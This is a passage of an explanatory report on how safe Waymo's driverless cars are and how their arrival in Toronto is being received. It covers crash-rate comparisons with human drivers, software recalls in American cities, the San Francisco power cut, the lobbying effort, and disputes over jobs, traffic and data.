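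The study's judgements are independent, but some of its data come from Waymo, which writes the crash descriptions and supplies the mileage. No national rule requires Waymo to publish its mileage. Still, Waymo would have to be overstating it threefold for the 68% reduction to disappear. Teoh and Kidd have also written guidelines for such studies with Waymo researchers, but that professional tie doesn't explain a difference this large.

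In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but said the federal data were not good enough for monitoring a large expansion. The results apply only to Waymo. Cruise, a rival that General Motors owned, also ran driverless cars in San Francisco, and in 2023 one of them dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another driver had knocked her into its path. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) cites that crash in arguing that nobody yet knows whether self-driving cars in general are safer than human drivers.

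Part of the drop in injuries is because robotaxis often travel empty, with nobody inside to be hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had no occupants. Jang (2026) measured this effect for driverless cars from all companies in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of those involving a driverless car injured someone, compared with 66% for human-driven vehicles. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the 28% to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven vehicles.

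That gap is in how often a crash injures someone, so it doesn't mean that empty cars account for 42% of Waymo's total injury reduction. Waymo also points out that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82%. The objection is weak for pedestrians and cyclists, who are equally exposed to an empty car and a full one.

Jang's study used a language model to sort the crash descriptions into the categories of a national sample of police-reported crashes. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a much smaller share for driverless cars, between 23% and 46% of the human share. A robotaxi turning left off College Street would risk this kind of crash with an oncoming car. These shares alone cannot show that such crashes are rarer per mile, and the finding depends partly on how well the model sorted the descriptions.

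However, Jang cites a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding that found automated vehicles nearly twice as likely as human-driven ones to have an accident while turning, and about five times as likely at dawn or dusk. The data included both self-driving cars and ordinary cars with driver assistance, so the results may have little to do with Waymo. They are still a reason to want separate figures for turning crashes per mile.

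Insurance claims offer another check because they don't depend on police reports. Swiss Re, a large company that insures other insurers, compared liability claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers from the same postal areas. Over 25.3 million miles in four cities, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Compared with newer human-driven cars, which have better safety equipment, Waymo (2024) reported reductions of 86% and 90%. The age of other people's cars therefore explains very little of Waymo's advantage.

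Swiss Re did this work with Waymo, so it is less independent than the IIHS study. Liability claims also don't capture every danger a car creates. If a Waymo car braked for no good reason and the driver behind hit it, that driver's insurer might well pay, and the claim would not count against Waymo.

Some critics accept the comparison with human drivers but object to using the average as the standard. That average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and Teoh and colleagues say that beating it does not make a car "safe". Streetsblog USA (2026), which campaigns for safer streets, called it a low bar in its report on the study. Waymo tests its software in simulations against an imaginary driver who is sober and always watching the road, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated. The average driver is still the right comparison for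 a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and an ordinary taxi on a typical street, but it is less helpful for a city deciding how much danger to accept from a company it could regulate.

### Why the results differ by city

Lorinc noticed that Waymo's improvement over human drivers was much larger in San Francisco than in Phoenix or Los Angeles, and wondered whether the city's hills contributed. He argued that Waymo should explain the difference before anyone assumed its results would apply in Toronto.

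Human drivers seem to explain most of this. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is much the same everywhere, but its human benchmark for San Francisco is more than three times the one for Phoenix. The human rates in the IIHS study look quite different.

| City | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark, Waymo | Human rate, Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
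| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's correction for unreported crashes accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two human rates. In San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is more than five times as high as the rate from Teoh and colleagues, the correction leaves much of the difference unexplained. Geography probably explains the rest. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the crowded streets where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places across the bay.

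Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, since a car that works downtown should be compared with human drivers downtown. But it makes the San Francisco result depend heavily on how well the weighting works. With the IIHS human crash rate, corrected for unreported crashes, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes there would be about 64% instead of 90%. Both reductions are large, and the true figure may lie between them.

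Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of crashes that a person would report to the police was only 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco, compared with 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles. Streetsblog USA suggests that inconsistent police reporting may be the reason. The mileage data are also suspect, because official estimates of human driving around San Francisco jumped by more than a quarter in 2024. This made the human crash rate look lower in the year Waymo did most of its driving there. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but that is based on only two crashes.

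### Applying the figures to Toronto

San Francisco is the closest match to central Toronto among the five cities because it is dense, has many pedestrians, and has rails on some streets. Awkwardly, it is one of Waymo's best cities in the company's own data but one of its worst in the IIHS data. Both sources still show fewer crashes than with human drivers.

These figures exclude freeways, and Waymo's cars evidently do a lot of their driving on slow city streets. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with limits of 25 miles an hour (40 kilometres an hour) or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. This counts against Lorinc's suspicion that much of the driving in Phoenix and Los Angeles took place on highways and wide arterial roads without pedestrians or parked cars. But it also makes the comparison with human drivers less even, because the human rates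 include more driving on faster roads, where crashes are often worse. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for the time of day. That may work against Waymo, since people crash more at night and 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers.

For a city like Toronto, the evidence is thinnest on cyclists. Waymo reports nine injury crashes with cyclists against 65 expected, an 86% reduction. Allowing only for chance, the reduction could be between about 74% and 94%. Teoh and colleagues found only three cyclist crashes, while their rate for human drivers implied two or three over the same distance. With so few crashes, their result was compatible with anything from 62% fewer crashes to nearly four times as many.

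The two sources differ mainly on how often human drivers hit cyclists, probably for the same reason as in San Francisco. At the IIHS human rate, corrected for unreported crashes, about 20 cyclist crashes would be expected over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, instead of 65. Waymo's nine crashes would then be a 55% reduction, with a range of roughly 15% to 79%. The 55% figure is probably too low because it doesn't account for how much Waymo drives in places with many cyclists, but it suggests that 86% is at the optimistic end of what the data support.

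Waymo's published crash types do not separate streetcars from other vehicles, so readers cannot tell from the table how its cars behave around rails or around passengers stepping into the road from an open streetcar door. The data also do not cover snow. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with California's transport regulator, rules out driverless operation when snow or ice has built up widely on the road.

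The benchmarks also all describe American drivers, and Toronto's may be better or worse. If Toronto drivers had serious crashes half as often as Waymo's overall benchmark assumes, the same Waymo record would be a reduction of about 90% instead of 95%. For injury crashes of all kinds, halving the benchmark would lower the reduction from 82% to about 64%. A proper Toronto benchmark would need local police records and traffic volumes, weighted toward the streets where Waymo plans to operate.

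Insurers face the same problem when they set prices for a fleet entering a new city. One approach is to start with the record from elsewhere and give local claims more weight as they accumulate. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies this to self-driving cars. Toronto could sensibly treat the American figures the same way. They justify expecting fewer injury crashes in ordinary weather than with human drivers, but the city should revise that estimate as it gathers local driving data.

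Lorinc found the general safety case "fairly compelling" but would rather Toronto waited to see how the cars do in London or Tokyo. Those cities would provide better evidence about cramped streets and heavy foot traffic, but little about streetcars or a Canadian winter, which Waymo will have to deal with in Toronto or a very similar city.

### Citywide totals, blocked roads and near misses

Waymo's data compare its own cars with human drivers and don't show that crashes fell across a whole city. Supporters sometimes claim more than the data show. In *Waymo to map Toronto ahead of planned 2028 robotaxi launch* (Vorano, 2026), Zeeshan Qadri, the president of a Canadian industry association for automated vehicles, said that Waymo had reduced the rate of accidents in every city it entered.

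Traffic injuries and deaths in San Francisco apparently didn't fall between 2023 and 2025. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) reports 2,896 injuries and 26 deaths in 2023, and 2,907 injuries and 27 deaths in 2025. It calls the rise in injuries 2.6%, though its own numbers give 0.4%. Neither figure is evidence that Waymo's cars are dangerous. In 2024 they drove 13.5 million miles in San Francisco, while people drove about 10.5 billion in the wider urban area, not counting freeways. Waymo's share was larger within the city, but still too small for even perfect cars to change the citywide totals much.

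The benefit also depends on which trips the robotaxis replace. Replacing a trip in somebody's own car probably makes the streets a little safer, but replacing a subway trip adds some risk because it puts another car on the road, even if that car crashes 82% less often than average.

Crash counts don't include problems that occur without a collision. A robotaxi that blocks a streetcar or an ambulance without touching anything isn't counted in Waymo's total, and American cities have had repeated problems with stopped cars. Waymo replies that its data include crashes in which another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars. This is true and addresses the concern about collisions, but not the concern about delays.

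Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. If a cyclist swerves to avoid a Waymo car that has pulled into the bike lane, and falls without touching it, the crash is not counted. The rule is fair in that police data generally leave out vehicles that nobody touched, so the human benchmark omits the same kind of crash. But the figures cannot show whether robotaxis cause such falls more or less often than human drivers do.

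Jang's data hint that stopping may contribute to some crashes. In sideswipes between a driverless car and another vehicle travelling the same way, the driverless car was standing still 65% of the time, compared with 6% for a human-driven vehicle in the same position. Many of those driverless cars may have been picking up passengers or waiting for a gap. Others may have stopped where a human driver would have kept moving, and the two cases can't be told apart from the crash reports alone.

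## October 2025 to autumn 2026: failures in American cities

Most of the failures that shaped opinion of Waymo before its cars reached Toronto injured nobody, so they hardly appear in the crash figures. Waymo's cars drove past school buses that were loading children, stopped in the streets during a power cut, and drove into flood water and closed freeway lanes. Between December 2025 and November 2026, the company filed at least five recalls with the American regulator NHTSA. In three of the five, the same kind of incident happened again after Waymo installed a fix or restricted its cars.

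### What a software recall is

A recall in the United States is a company's formal notice to NHTSA that a vehicle or piece of equipment has a safety defect, and a plan to fix it. The maker of an ordinary car writes to the owners, who take their cars to a dealer. In a software recall, the fix is new code, which Waymo can install itself because it owns all its robotaxis.

Waymo often fixes a fault before it issues a recall, so a headline about thousands of recalled cars may describe work the company has already done. Waymo finished correcting its school bus fault on 17 November 2025, decided on a recall on 2 December and filed the papers on 10 December. In other cases it had not finished a fix when it filed, and it limited where and when the cars could drive until the fix was ready.

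| Filed | Fault | Cars | Fix at the time of filing | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Driving on past a stopped school bus | 3,067 | New software, already installed | More incidents; NHTSA is reviewing the fix |
| 6 May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for flood water on faster roads | 3,791 | Driving restrictions only | More cars entered flooded areas that month |
| 2 July 2026 | Driving at speed into freeway construction zones | 3,871 | New software, already installed | More incidents from October |
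| 19 November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Freeway rides suspended | Waymo was still working on a fix in late November |
| 19 November 2026 | Failing to stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | New software, already installed | Too early to tell |

The number of cars mostly reflects the fleet's size at the time rather than how many cars malfunctioned, which was usually a few dozen at most.

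Two federal agencies investigate these incidents. NHTSA can force a company to recall a product. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for causes and recommends changes but cannot enforce them (Education Week, 2026).

### Stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety driver came out of a side street in Atlanta, facing the right side of a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, passed near the children getting off and continued down the bus's left side. NHTSA learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, officials thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

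In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed the problem to a software update. The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. A car waiting for a school bus could then wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way. The feature had not caused this problem before the update.

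Waymo's engineers found the fault in October and installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. But Austin's school district had documented 19 incidents in that city alone by 24 November, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email to Waymo from the head of NHTSA's defects office. In one, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing the street.

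The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were being picked up and dropped off, and Topka asked whether it would. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that five of the district's incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated the software. Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

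The next well-documented failure involved a mistake by a remote worker. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus on the other side of the road. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A staff member in Novi, Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) doesn't explain why the staff member got it wrong. The November software fix alone could not have prevented this kind of error, because the car had already stopped when a person gave it the wrong information.

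Another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on 25 March while children were boarding, and the NTSB added the incident to its investigation, as Talk1370 (2026) reported. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall fixed the defect, covering 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). That is strong evidence that the first fix was incomplete, though remote staff may have caused some of the later incidents.

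Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. Five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January, four of them before the Waymo car did. Austin's district has recorded thousands of violations in a school year, and officials attribute the vast majority to human drivers, School Bus Fleet reported. But Austin also has far more human drivers than Waymo cars. A fair comparison would require data on how often each kind of driver met a stopped school bus, which the totals don't include.

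School buses in Toronto have the same flashing lights and stop arms. Ontario law requires drivers in both directions to stop for them, unless a median divides the road.

### Why one fault can affect every car

Waymo's cars share most of their software, so a single release put the school bus fault in thousands of them. The company removed that particular fault from all of them in 12 days, whereas many owners of ordinary cars never bring them in for a recall.

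The school bus case also shows a drawback of frequent updates. A change to one part of the software disrupted another part that had worked properly, so a good record with last year's version does not guarantee a good record with this year's. Waymo installs updates in stages, which gives it a chance to catch a new fault before every car has it, but the August release reached most of the fleet before anyone noticed the problem.

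Waymo received 12 citations for the school bus fault over seven weeks, during which its fleet drove roughly 14 million miles. That is less than one citation per million miles. Ten test cars each driving 100 miles a day would need nearly three years to cover a million miles. Toronto's test fleet could therefore drive for a long time without showing a fault like this one, even if every car had it. Waymo would do better to stage encounters with school buses on a closed course or in simulation than to wait for them to happen.

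Cars with the same weakness usually have trouble at different times and places. The problem is much more serious when something triggers that weakness in hundreds of cars at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo told California's transport regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

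The software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to. Sometimes, though, the car first asks remote assistance to confirm that it can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge of these requests created a backlog. Cars waited for answers on streets that were already jammed.

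*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials used Waymo's data to count nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. That is about two for every Waymo car that drove in the area.

Remote assistance can quickly become overloaded. As a rough example, suppose 800 cars each reach a dark signal every four minutes, and 20 staff members each take 30 seconds to answer a request. The staff can answer 40 requests a minute. If the cars ask for help at one signal in ten, they send 20 requests a minute and get an answer almost immediately. If they ask at more than one in five, requests arrive faster than the staff can answer them.

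If cars request help at one signal in three, 800 moving cars would send about 67 requests a minute, more than the staff can handle. The queue would eventually stop growing because waiting cars send no new requests. By then, about 320 cars would be stopped in the street, each for about eight minutes. The real numbers were surely different, but any remote assistance service has a limit like this, and delays grow sharply once requests exceed it.

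A larger staff can handle more requests but costs money on days when nothing goes wrong. Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests, saying it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check that Waymo had added as a precaution, so the cars must judge dark intersections well on their own.

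The backlog may not have been the only problem. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, which the cars need to reach remote staff. Waymo's public explanation covered only the backlog, and it is unclear how much lost connections contributed. Some robotaxis also blocked one another. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, pointed out on Stanford CIS's website that clearing such a jam may mean moving certain cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

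Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The cars do seem to have worked as Waymo designed them, but the software sent the requests and Waymo had to change it to prevent a repeat, so the two explanations overlap.

The stoppages also affected emergency crews. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that a dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. City dispatchers called the hotline 31 times in all, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, told the state regulator of three events in which self-driving cars directly affected the fire department's response, and cautioned that city records could not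 show the full effect. Nobody has publicly linked an injury to the stopped cars, but delays to fire crews could easily cause harm.

Waymo paused its service that evening and brought the cars back to its depots in waves. It apologized at a city hearing in March 2026. City officials and the company agreed that moving disabled cars had depended too much on first responders, according to a summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. Even one car can obstruct first responders, as when a Waymo car blocked an ambulance in Austin.

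California's new rules for driverless cars require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and clear their cars from an emergency zone within two minutes of an order, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. These limits are easier to enforce than the general plan for dealing with emergency crews that Ontario requires before driverless testing.

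Toronto has large power cuts too. An ice storm in December 2013 left about 300,000 of the local utility's customers without electricity, some of them for days. Streetcars in the affected areas would also lose power, so a robotaxi stuck on the rails might not delay them at first, but it could still delay fire trucks, ambulances and buses. For now, the person at the wheel of each Waymo car in Toronto can drive it through a dark intersection without waiting for outside help.

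### The child in Santa Monica

In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a student near an elementary school in Santa Monica, a city next to Los Angeles. The student reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance, according to preliminary NTSB findings cited in the Santa Monica Daily Press. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry. A remote assistance worker called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, where it stayed until police came.

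Waymo said the child ran out from behind a tall parked vehicle, and the car braked from about 17 miles an hour (27 kilometres an hour) to under 6 before it hit the child. The company argued that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour. That difference would matter because a car moving at 14 miles an hour has more than five times the kinetic energy it has at 6.

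In its comparison, Waymo assumes that the human driver would have been travelling at the same 17 miles an hour. NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January, partly to determine whether the car was cautious enough for a street so close to a school. With one second to react and hard braking, a driver needs about 12 metres to stop from 17 miles an hour, but only about 6 metres from 10. A careful parent driving past a line of parked cars at drop-off time might well have been going that slowly, so the car may have been going too fast for the street even if it reacted faster than a person could.

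Both federal investigations were apparently still open in late November 2026, and Waymo has not recalled its software over this crash. Children also run out between parked cars near schools in Toronto. A specialist in the driver's seat could slow the car in advance, but would probably be too late to help once a child appeared.

In San Francisco, a Waymo car approaching an intersection narrowly avoided hitting another child, a toddler in the crosswalk, according to the OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Deployment Raises Safety Concerns After Near-Miss in San Francisco*. This short AI-generated summary of news coverage does not give the car's speed or its distance from the child, so it is unclear whether the car braked late or stopped normally and frightened the people nearby.

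### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour (64 kilometres an hour). It slowed down but drove into the water and was swept away, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Nobody was hurt.

Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but continued at a lower speed. The defect was in how the system responded to water on faster roads. Waymo did not explain why the software allowed the car to continue.

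The same day, Waymo changed its weather rules and maps to restrict where and when its cars could drive if there was a high risk of meeting a flooded, higher-speed road. The recall followed on 6 May and covered both the fifth and sixth generations of its driving system. In its reply, NHTSA (2026) noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a permanent remedy and told it to describe one in an amended filing.

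About two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and because more cars had driven into flooded areas despite the restrictions, according to SFist (2026). Restrictions based on weather and maps depend on predicting where water will collect. A sudden storm can flood an underpass in minutes, so the car still needs to stop when it detects deep water ahead.

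The floods added to local complaints in Dallas, where Waymo was expanding. One resident told CBS News that she had seen about five worrying incidents, including a car that failed to pull over for a fire truck (*Dallas residents raise safety concerns as Waymo expands*). Another resident posted a video that appeared to show a Waymo car running a red light. Accounts like these can alert a city to a problem, but no one can tell from them how common it is without knowing how many trips the cars made.

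Toronto has similar floods. In July 2024, heavy rain flooded the Don Valley Parkway, an expressway that runs beside a river into downtown, and trapped drivers in their cars. The parkway is a faster road than the one in San Antonio.

### Closed freeway lanes and police hand signals

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction started in April 2026, when six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had improved how the cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven more cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo then suspended freeway rides.

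Waymo reported two causes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Sometimes the software failed to recognize the construction zone. In other cases it gave too much weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway and moved the car into the closed lane. The second cause resembles the school bus fault because a rule meant to prevent one problem overrode a more important rule.

New software was supposed to recognize construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car down when it might be in one. Waymo began to resume freeway rides on 25 June. The incidents started again in the fall, with eight in closed lanes from 1 October to 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

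Two of the November incidents led California's Department of Motor Vehicles to ban Waymo's driverless service from freeways on 11 November. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. The department called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The ban led Waymo to suspend paid freeway rides everywhere.

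According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That is hard to accept after 13 cars entered construction zones in the spring and the problem returned within months of a fleet-wide fix. The lack of injuries is less reassuring than it would be for other faults, because road workers on foot have little protection from a car at freeway speed. California will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that its cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles, and the state has given no date.

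Toronto closes its two main downtown expressways, the Don Valley Parkway and the Gardiner Expressway, for maintenance on some nights and weekends. Waymo could avoid these closures by staying off the expressways at first. Construction on ordinary streets would be much harder to avoid. A subway project has kept part of Queen Street, in the middle of downtown, closed since 2023. The freeway recalls are weak evidence of how the cars would handle street construction, because vehicles move more slowly there and the closures look different.

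The other November recall is more relevant to downtown driving. A Waymo car was following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly blocked the officer from view, and the car was then in a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall. A human driver would normally remember the officer's signal and keep waiting if a truck passed between them. The software has to do the same in Toronto, where police officers and traffic agents direct cars by hand at busy intersections and construction sites, and a passing streetcar can hide an officer for several seconds.

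## November 2025 to October 2026: lobbying and the dispute over jobs, traffic and data

In the year before Waymo's cars arrived, people in Toronto raised concerns beyond crashes. The mayor asked what would happen to taxi and ride-hail drivers, while critics warned about traffic and American access to video of the city's streets. Job losses and extra traffic would come mainly with the paid service planned for 2028, but the concern about video already applies because the cameras record even when a person is driving.

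### The lobbying

Waymo started lobbying in Ontario a few months before its first school bus recall. In late July 2025, three consultants from StrategyCorp registered with the province's integrity commissioner on the company's behalf. They wanted to discuss rules for the "commercial deployment of autonomous vehicles", according to *Could driverless vehicles soon land on Ontario's roads?* (Vigliotti, 2025). The pilot program already allowed testing, so Waymo was evidently considering a paid service from the beginning.

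Waymo then turned to the city, with a Toronto lobbying registration dated 6 November 2025. It covers by-laws and regulations on "operational authorizations, commercial operations, goods delivery operations and ridehail operations", as quoted in blogTO's *Waymo self-driving taxis could be coming to Toronto*. The mention of goods suggests that Waymo wanted the option of making deliveries as well as carrying passengers. A registration lists who may lobby and on what subjects, but not what anyone said.

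The people registered to lobby for Waymo in Toronto included Tekedra Mawakana, its co-chief executive, and two other employees, Tech Newsday reported. Penrose (2025) described a nationwide push in *Alphabet-owned Waymo registers six lobbyists to promote self-driving cars*. The company also lobbied British Columbia to lift its ban on self-driving taxis, according to iPhone in Canada's *Waymo Lobbies B.C. Government to Lift Ban on Self-Driving Taxis* (2026). Lobbied Canada's *Waymo* page listed 29 lobbying communications in a year.

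Waymo's staff and consultants had been talking to Toronto city officials, including transportation department managers and members of the mayor's staff, since December 2025. By April 2026 Waymo had told Mayor Olivia Chow's office that it planned to apply to the provincial pilot program. *Doubts loom over Waymo taking over Toronto streets with robo taxis*, a blogTO article based on Toronto Star reporting, adds that Waymo had made no specific request of the mayor. Her press secretary pointed out that the province regulates driverless cars.

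The city could not approve or refuse the tests, but Waymo still had reason to talk to it, because Toronto licenses taxis and ride-hail services and may have some say over a paid service later. In his December column, Lorinc predicted that the city would face intense corporate pressure to agree, as it had when Uber arrived about a dozen years earlier.

### What the politicians, companies and critics wanted

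Chow would not support Waymo if it "costs jobs, drives down wages for other workers" or adds to precarious work, her spokesperson said in CP24's *Could self-driving rideshare vehicles be coming to Toronto?* The spokesperson added that Waymo had to show that it would do none of these things. No robotaxi company could meet that condition if it were taken literally, since every fare a robotaxi takes from a human driver lowers that driver's income. The condition also had no legal force over the tests.

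Premier Doug Ford's views are harder to establish. blogTO reported that he, too, had concerns about local jobs, but its only evidence was that he was reportedly aware of how it would look to let an American tech company replace ride-hail drivers, which doesn't show that he opposed the plan. His government didn't answer the Star's questions.

His government's October approval of Waymo's testing is better evidence. According to McGrath, the province broadly favours automated vehicles on the grounds that they support jobs in Ontario's auto industry. That reasoning fits Waymo poorly, because its first cars in Toronto are electric Jaguar I-Pace SUVs, as Vorano reported, and no Ontario plant builds them. McGrath thinks angry motorists, to whom Ford has been very responsive, are the greater political danger for Waymo.

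Waymo argued mainly that its service would improve safety. Mawakana told The Canadian Press, in a story carried by CP24, that the company was committed to safer streets and more accessible mobility. On its Toronto page, Waymo also promotes its all-electric fleet and predicts that the service will complement public transit. On jobs, Waymo pointed to its partnership with Element Fleet Management, a Toronto company that will maintain the cars and handle customer service. The two companies promised "hundreds of roles", according to Nichols.

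Waymo says it can give more independence to people who cannot drive because of a disability, which is plausible for some of them. A blind person could travel alone without worrying that a driver would refuse a guide dog, although she would still have to find the car at the curb. But an ordinary SUV has no ramp for someone who has to stay in a wheelchair, and without a driver there is nobody to fold a walker or help a frail passenger to the door. Waymo could add accessible vehicles before 2028, but the Jaguars alone would leave out many of the people who have the most trouble getting around.

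Other supporters came mostly from the tech world. The Toronto chapter of Build Canada, a group that publishes policy memos, wanted the city to be an early adopter. Steven Waslander, a University of Toronto professor who works on robotics, told CP24 that self-driving cars see in every direction and never get tired or bored.

The most organized opposition came from Technologists for Democracy, a Toronto group that works on technology, privacy and accountability. Its petition, published on 29 April by Khasir (2026), in *Tell Doug Ford*, asks the premier to refuse Waymo and makes five complaints:

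- American authorities could gain access to Canadians' data.
- Local drivers could lose their jobs, with some of the remaining work going abroad.
- Public transit could lose riders who can afford to pay more.
- Congestion could get worse.
- Ontarians have had no say.

Technologists for Democracy's *TfD Weekly* (2026) still listed the campaign as active in September. On 16 October, the day of Waymo's announcement, the group asked officials to pause the rollout and consult residents.

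The complaint about having no say has some basis, since the province never replied to city council's objection to the Magna trial. Toronto's own politicians also paid little attention to the issue. Waymo's plans had been public since April, but McGrath observed on 20 October, near the end of the municipal election campaign, that nobody had debated them in the campaign.

### Jobs

The effect on drivers depends on how Waymo's passengers would otherwise have travelled. A Waymo trip that replaces an Uber ride costs a human driver a fare, while one that replaces a subway ride costs the transit agency a fare and puts another car on the road. The petition warns about both kinds of harm, and both could happen, but no single trip can cause both. If more of the trips replace Uber rides, drivers will lose more fares, but the harm to transit and traffic will probably be smaller.

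Toronto licenses tens of thousands of ride-hail drivers in addition to its taxi drivers. The number of licences is a poor measure of jobs, because some drivers work full-time and others only a few hours a week. Neither Chow's statement nor the petition includes an estimate of how many people make a living from driving.

There also seems to be no good study of what happened to drivers' jobs or pay after robotaxis came to a city. Phoenix has had driverless rides since 2020 and San Francisco has had a full commercial service since 2023, so Uber and Lyft probably have relevant data. Even with that data, the effect of robotaxis would be hard to isolate, because drivers' earnings also depend on how many other people are driving and how large a cut the apps take. Nichols mentions research by Chamber of Progress, a tech industry policy group, on the economic benefits for Canada. That research can't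 replace such a study, because it covers potential benefits and comes from an interested party.

A rough calculation gives a sense of the possible job losses. By Casaletto's figures, each Waymo car makes about 125 paid trips a week. At that rate, a fleet of 500 cars in Toronto would make 62,500 trips a week, as many as about 830 full-time human drivers if each driver makes 75. If half of the fleet's passengers would otherwise have hailed a human driver, it would take away the equivalent of about 415 full-time jobs.

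Thousands of drivers would more likely face longer waits between fares than lose their jobs outright. For example, a driver who makes two trips an hour at $12 each earns $24 an hour before expenses. If robotaxis took a tenth of the trips and no drivers quit, her earnings would fall to $21.60 an hour, while her insurance and car payments stayed the same. That drop would break Chow's condition on wages even if no one lost a job.

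Waymo's "hundreds" of new jobs could come close to the number lost in this example. But they would be different jobs, and a 60-year-old taxi driver can't count on Element hiring him as a mechanic. Some are also likely to be temporary, such as validation driving, which means sitting at the wheel during tests. Waymo will need far fewer people for that once its cars run with nobody in the driver's seat.

 

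A robotaxi costs far more than an ordinary car, and its owner has to recover most of the extra cost by paying for less labour. If the number of rides in Toronto stayed the same, there would be less work. Cheaper or quicker rides could attract new customers, which would mean more cars to clean and repair, but some of those customers would be switching from the subway.

Some of the work would also be done elsewhere, as the petition says. iPhone in Canada reported that Waymo uses remote workers in the Philippines to guide cars that get stuck, and the remote worker who misjudged the Austin school bus was in Michigan. However, customer service for Toronto is supposed to go through Element.

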